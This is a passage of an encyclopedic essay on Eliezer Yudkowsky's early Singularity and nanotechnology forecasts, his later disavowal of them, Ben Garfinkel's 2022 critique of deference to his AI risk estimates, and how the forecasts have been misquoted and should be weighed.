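On his personal homepage, Yudkowsky later told readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" also named Eliezer Yudkowsky. In one version of the notice he added that 2002 and 2003 were "an iffy call", and in another that he did not share this person's opinions. On a later website, he calls everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". Part of that page seems to date from about 2006, since it mentions a book due late that year. Both notices cover the essay and every Singularity date he gave up to October 2001. The later notice also covers the range he gave in January 2002, which the homepage notice treats as doubtful.

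The notice does not specify which ideas he had found to be wrong. Yudkowsky was more specific in a message of 29 December 2004 to SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, where he admitted that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. People around him had kept repeating that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it had prepared him to make the opposite mistake about AI. He also gave up the main theme of the 1996 essay, the claim that nobody can predict anything about a mind smarter than a human. He wrote that he used to say this when intelligence was "a sacred mystery" to him. He now thought that anyone who started a friendly AI would need a strong prediction of its effects, even if only an abstract one.

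He returned to these errors in a series of autobiographical blog posts in September 2008. In one of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he calls his younger self "Eliezer1997" and says that his more embarrassing error was to take "a mysterious view of morality". That view led him to expect smarter minds to be ethical, which is why he called in 1996 for reaching the Singularity as fast as possible. But a mind can be very good at reaching its goals without those goals being good. For example, if a superintelligence worked out what is valuable and pursued it, a copy whose goals were reversed just before it acted would be equally intelligent but do the opposite.

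Once Yudkowsky stopped assuming that an AI would automatically be benevolent, an early target date looked dangerous. By 2004 he believed that a friendly AI was harder to build than an AI that merely improved itself. Someone had to solve the harder problem first, and a team that hurried to finish by 2005 or 2008 might solve only the easier one. He also no longer believed that he could "throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem", which undercut the confidence behind his first reason of January 2001.

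Yudkowsky described the end of his "childhood technophilia" in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a post of 30 September 2008. He criticised people who were deeply afraid that a rival would build AI first, but to whom the thought that their own mistake could kill six billion people was not quite real. He had once talked the same way, but then realised that even the best project could fail and kill everyone, because being better than the others would not make it good enough.

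His loss of faith in speed did not immediately change his dates. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* places the events in these posts between roughly 2000 and 2003, with the final change in 2003. He gave the range of 2005 to 2020 twice during those years. In the 2004 message, he still listed self-improving AI within ten years and smarter-than-human AI within twenty among the "daring thoughts" that academics failed to consider.

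### What he kept, and why he stopped naming years

Yudkowsky never withdrew the claim that a self-improving AI could advance very fast. His 2004 message was a reply to Justin Corwin, who expected AI to progress through a series of plateaus, with time to make money along the way. Yudkowsky wrote that Corwin's chief mistake was leaving out self-improvement. A program still below human level might become able to improve itself and then go "FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway, in which case the profitable decade would never happen. His website also keeps Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, while describing his work as having little to do with Moore's law.

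Yudkowsky also kept part of the doubling argument. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he recalls questioning the futurist Ray Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004. Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain in the 2020s and Moore's law to continue on the same track for decades afterwards. Yudkowsky asked whether AIs that thought thousands of times faster than people would break the curve, since they could spend thousands of subjective years working on new hardware. Kurzweil answered that their faster research was what would keep the curve on track.

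In the same essay, he attacks forecasts of the 2021 kind and repeats his January 2001 argument about slow neurons. He still considers it obvious that a skilled builder could make a mind with less computing power than a brain uses. But he no longer derives a date from this, because the power required depends on how much people know about building minds, and nobody can plot the growth of that knowledge. He had made a similar point in 2004, when he told Corwin that nobody can say how difficult a problem is without knowing exactly how to solve it.

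Yudkowsky does not think the target of 2005 was completely foolish. For all he knew in 1999, six years of very hard work might have been enough. He now thinks his mistake was to treat Moravec's estimate as relevant, when the correct answer was "I don't know." He expects that people won't be able to predict when human-level AI will arrive until it is perhaps two years away, and possibly not even then. He notes that people thought flight and nuclear weapons were fifty years away when they were two years away.

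By 2021 Yudkowsky considered naming years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and he declined to turn his intuitions into probabilities because he feared the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. He had also learned to move his private expectations somewhat later, because events kept happening more slowly than he guessed, but he conceded that his behaviour seemed to imply a median date well before 2050.

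## Whether the early dates count against Yudkowsky's later forecasts

By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, was almost certain to kill everyone. Many readers could not check his arguments, so they had to decide how far to trust his judgement. His early forecasts are some evidence of how reliable his judgement is, but his critics and defenders disagree about how much.

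### Garfinkel's case against deference

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the most detailed criticism. Ben Garfinkel, who had also written about AI risk, granted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone else, but argued that people should give his estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has spent a lot of time on it. He thought Yudkowsky's record was fairly mixed at best and showed a tendency to express dramatic views with too much confidence. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage.

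Garfinkel gave six examples, which he called cherry-picked. He thought only two had clearly turned out wrong, and both come from the years Yudkowsky later disowned. One is a forecast about molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. In an essay last updated when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive no later than 2010, and he considered its deliberate misuse virtually certain. Garfinkel found this strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's later warnings about AI, because in both cases Yudkowsky had thought hard about a new technology and concluded, with far more confidence than most people, that it would soon kill everyone.

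The other clear miss is the Singularity Institute's prediction that its AI would exceed human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel connected this with the Institute's technical work of the time, such as Flare, a programming language for building a seed AI. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language. Garfinkel admitted that he had not properly read some of Yudkowsky's technical papers from this period, but his impression was that they had been of little use to later AI research.

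Garfinkel's other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing an AI that could reprogram itself and set off an intelligence explosion. Garfinkel thought the later importance of huge amounts of computing power and data counted against this picture. He also criticised Yudkowsky for putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the arguments still had large gaps, and for relying on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about consistent preferences to predict how advanced AI will behave. He complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

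Garfinkel does not name "Staring into the Singularity" or mention 2021. He does not give the title of the essay containing the nanotechnology forecast, although his description would fit a late revision of the 1996 essay. He bases his criticism of the AI dates only on the Institute's later range, which was a more confident forecast than the 1996 calculation and turned out to be wrong.

After a long discussion in the comments, Garfinkel conceded that the post had not done enough to support its main claim. It listed failures without weighing them against Yudkowsky's experience and his role in developing the arguments about AI risk. Garfinkel said he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided every stage of Yudkowsky's career, and used the examples that came to mind first. He then realised that he could not defend such a broad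 claim. He said he would add caveats to the coherence example or drop it, but he still thought the record suggested "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions".

Other critics have used the dates with less care. In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that the most realistic year for a seed AI to take off was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. Another member, den Otter, concluded that they needed a spacecraft to escape in. Lyle Burkhead quoted Yudkowsky's dates and den Otter's reply, and told the list that they were as out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. Burkhead was reacting to how strange the discussion looked to an outsider, which is not an argument about when AI would arrive.

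A satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum from November 2025 or later, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes the same 1999 message at length. "Grey goo" is the scenario in which self-replicating nanobots kill everyone. The post uses expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. It argues that if the future could hold 10⁵² lives, a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving them is worth 10¹² lives, which at $3,000 a life justifies spending $3 quadrillion. The narrator then asks for $1 million a year. The satire is an effective criticism of anyone who multiplies enormous stakes by invented probabilities, but the size of the stakes has no bearing on whether a given date was reasonable.

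### The defence and Garfinkel's replies

Several commenters thought it unfair to use something Yudkowsky wrote when he was barely twenty, and one compared it to a typically dumb high-school essay. Garfinkel had raised the issue of age himself, but he did not think twenty was all that young and expected people's styles of thinking to last. He also rejected the comparison with a school essay, because very few people that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it.

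One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that someone who acts on an unusual belief deserves more credit than a student who holds an equally unusual belief just as confidently and does nothing about it. Another, who had spent much of their own teens working against state surveillance, thought Yudkowsky had gone further mainly because he was home-schooled. These are good reasons to admire Yudkowsky's initiative, and his decision to act on the forecast shows that he took it seriously, but none of this makes the forecast any better.

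Defenders also pointed out that Yudkowsky had disowned his early work many times, including on his own website. Garfinkel had mentioned this in the post. He answered that Yudkowsky's accounts of his early mistakes mostly explained why it took him so long to worry about misaligned AI, not why his forecasts had been so confident.

The selection of examples was a more serious problem. One commenter noted that the two clear misses both came from early in Yudkowsky's career, so they could not show a pattern throughout it. Another thought that the neutral title made a one-sided list look like a balanced assessment. Garfinkel accepted that another title might have been better, but said that he had labelled the examples clearly. He defended using old forecasts by saying that more recent ones about transformative technology are harder to judge. This is true, but a list of old forecasts provides little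 evidence about whether Yudkowsky's judgement has improved.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the whole method. He argued that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that most people with cleaner records have never made any big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed correcting for that and still taking the general direction of Yudkowsky's views very seriously. Garfinkel replied that being an unusually original thinker does not make someone's probabilities unusually reliable, and that it matters a great deal whether the risk of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%.

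Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave an example of how much the number can matter. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic helps only in the remaining one case in 10,000, so work on pandemics loses nearly all of its value as protection against extinction. If the risk from AI is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half of its value. Others doubted that Yudkowsky held so extreme a view, and Ngo guessed that his figure was about 95%, which would still leave only a twentieth of the value. Ngo answered that people should divide their resources among several whole worldviews instead of borrowing Yudkowsky's probabilities one at a time, because a moderate error in one person's confidence would then change less. People would still have to decide how much weight to give Yudkowsky's worldview, and his record is relevant to that decision.

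One defender said that from roughly 2004 to 2014 Yudkowsky was the best person in the world to listen to about AI risk, but later thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom had probably been slightly better. The disputed Singularity dates all come from before that period. Another defender pointed to Nate Soares, the head of Yudkowsky's institute, who came to the field much later and holds similar views. If Soares reached those views independently, objections to Yudkowsky's record would do little to weaken them. But a critic replied that the institute was unlikely to choose a director who disagreed with its founder.

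### How accurately people cite the dates

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, listed 2005 as Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity. The list appeared in an essay on what Kelly called the Maes-Garreau Point, where he suggested that people tend to predict the Singularity for just before the year they expect to die. A LessWrong commenter objected that 2005 was only the low end of Yudkowsky's range. By the same method, someone who thought that between 100 and 500 people had attended an event would be recorded as estimating 100. The commenter found similar problems elsewhere in the list, such as a date of 2004 for Bostrom, who had spread his probability across the whole century and beyond.

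Kelly gave no references, so 2005 could also have come from one of Yudkowsky's target dates. Neither source would make 2005 Yudkowsky's best guess. The entry also gives little support to Kelly's theory, because Yudkowsky would have been in his mid-twenties in 2005 and about forty at the later end of the range.

Wikipedia and the philosopher David Chalmers have both given 2021 as the year in which Yudkowsky predicted a Singularity. That year is better read as his date for computers matching the brain, with the Singularity about four years later. According to one online tracker of predictions, Yudkowsky "later revised" 2021 to 2025, but this is probably wrong. Both years fit his reasoning of November 1996, and when he did change his mind, he moved the date up from 2025 to 2008. That change made his prediction less accurate, whereas the tracker makes him look like someone who kept postponing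 a failed prediction.

The worst misquotation is in Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of failed predictions, where Yudkowsky gives a better than 70% chance that molecular nanotechnology will arrive between 2003 and 2015. The archive puts this in quotation marks and credits Garfinkel's post, but the sentence does not appear there. It probably grew out of the March 1999 message, in which Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of "making it" and named 2003 as the earliest year for a war fought with nanotechnology. The satirical post combines these into a 70% chance of extinction from nanotechnology, with a catastrophe between 2003 and 2015. The archive's version also changes the chance of extinction into a chance of the technology arriving.

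The entry also claims that Yudkowsky has admitted the estimate was badly miscalibrated. But in the post it cites, one of Garfinkel's main complaints is that Yudkowsky never acknowledged such mistakes.

Yudkowsky did publish odds on when nanotechnology would arrive, and they count against him nearly as much as the invented ones. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he combined a date of 2015 from Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, with other expert guesses and recent developments. He gave a 65% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2007 and 2015, a 95% chance between 2002 and 2020, and even odds by 2012. He then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and new investment.

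Garfinkel makes a smaller mistake in dating the Institute's AI forecast to 2001, as *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* cites an archived copy from October 2000. He also leaves out the Institute's warning that its timescale was "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding.

### How much the early forecasts prove

A prediction is still evidence of how a forecaster once reasoned, even if the forecaster has since disowned it. In October 2001, Yudkowsky gave a 90% probability to a Singularity between 2005 and 2020. A well-calibrated forecaster misses a 90% range one time in ten, and a 95% range, like the one for nanotechnology, one time in twenty. A forecaster whose ranges are right only half the time, however confident they sound, is five times as likely to miss the first and ten times as likely to miss the second. If the two misses were independent, together they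 would multiply the odds that Yudkowsky was the second kind of forecaster rather than the first by 50. But they came from the same outlook, and if such forecasts always fail together, the factor is only ten.

This calculation assumes that nobody went looking for misses. A well-calibrated person who gave twenty 90% confidence ranges would miss about two, and a critic could easily collect those two. Garfinkel expected that a complete review would make Yudkowsky look better. But Yudkowsky planned his career around these forecasts, so they were not minor remarks that a critic had to search for, and they deserve more weight than two forecasts chosen at random.

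The early dates also deserve less weight if Yudkowsky has since corrected the error behind them, and Garfinkel overstated his case on this point. Six months before Garfinkel's post, Yudkowsky had criticised his own 1999 method for predicting when AI would arrive. That criticism goes well beyond the general notice on his website, but it doesn't cover his nanotechnology forecast, and it did not make him less confident about doom.

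An exchange from November 1999 makes that confidence look odd. Den Otter had written that an AI Singularity would kill everyone, with a probability of "99.something %". Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a controversial question with no direct evidence, on which one person is 70% sure of a theory and another is 99% sure of a different one, and to say which of them is more likely to be totally wrong. Yudkowsky has since moved close to den Otter's position. He has given many more arguments for it than den Otter did, but his question is still worth asking of anyone who is almost certain about something without precedent.

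Yudkowsky set 2010 as a target and had not called it the most likely date, so missing it was not a failed prediction. But setting a target implies that the goal is possible. Yudkowsky assumed in his plan that a well-organised project had some real chance of building a seed AI within ten years, which now looks far too optimistic. The Institute called its range of 2005 to 2020 a "best guess", so that range was a forecast rather than a target. It depended on funding, which makes it harder to score, but a forecaster who expects money to be short should give a later date.

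The nanotechnology odds were also conditional on no Singularity coming first. None did, so the forecast can count as a miss. The same reasoning applies to his 2020 date for AI without special effort. Defenders therefore cannot treat all the early dates as targets rather than forecasts.

Yudkowsky's later warnings about AI also rest on different reasoning from his early dates. He got the date of 2021 by comparing hardware with the brain, a method he has rejected. The warnings do not need a date. They depend mainly on how hard it is to give a powerful AI the right goals, a problem he barely recognised when he was naming years. A poor record of predicting when AI will be built therefore does not show that the warnings are wrong.

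Some of Yudkowsky's old reasoning survived. In 2001 he believed he could build a seed AI on ordinary computers, and in the 2008 debate he pictured a basement team. Both ideas assume that insight matters far more than computing power. When Hanson asked in that debate about economic growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded wrong except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected the AI to need some years to reach a critical point first. Even this slower version requires a sudden jump, and the early misses are relevant evidence about that part of his later view.

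In its 2000 statement, the Institute answered "Yes" to the question of whether its AI would be friendly to humanity, and added that the Institute would not exist if its members believed otherwise. This claim is more damaging than the statement's dates, because Yudkowsky later came to the opposite conclusion about AI in general, again with great confidence. His change of mind shows that he can abandon a central belief, but it also suggests that his certainty is not much of a guide to the truth.

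### The forecast in late 2026

There was no Singularity in 2021, and none by the end of 2025, when the essay's four-year runaway would have finished. The essay's central idea has nevertheless started to look much less fanciful, because AI now does a measurable share of the research that improves AI. This supports Yudkowsky's belief that machines would take over a growing part of AI research within a few decades, and it makes Burkhead's comparison with Scientology look worse. The original date also looks better than its replacement, since 2025 was closer than 2008 to when AI began to do this work. But neither date was right, and Yudkowsky moved to the worse one after several more years of thought.

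The doubling argument remains unproven, because AI's role in research does not show that each advance takes half as long as the last. The argument also concerned AIs that make computer chips faster, whereas much recent progress comes from better software and training. AI systems that help with research still depend on people and on the slow work of building chips and data centres.

Garfinkel and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely AI is to kill everyone. Rapid progress makes that question more urgent, but it does not show that 95% is a better estimate than 5%.
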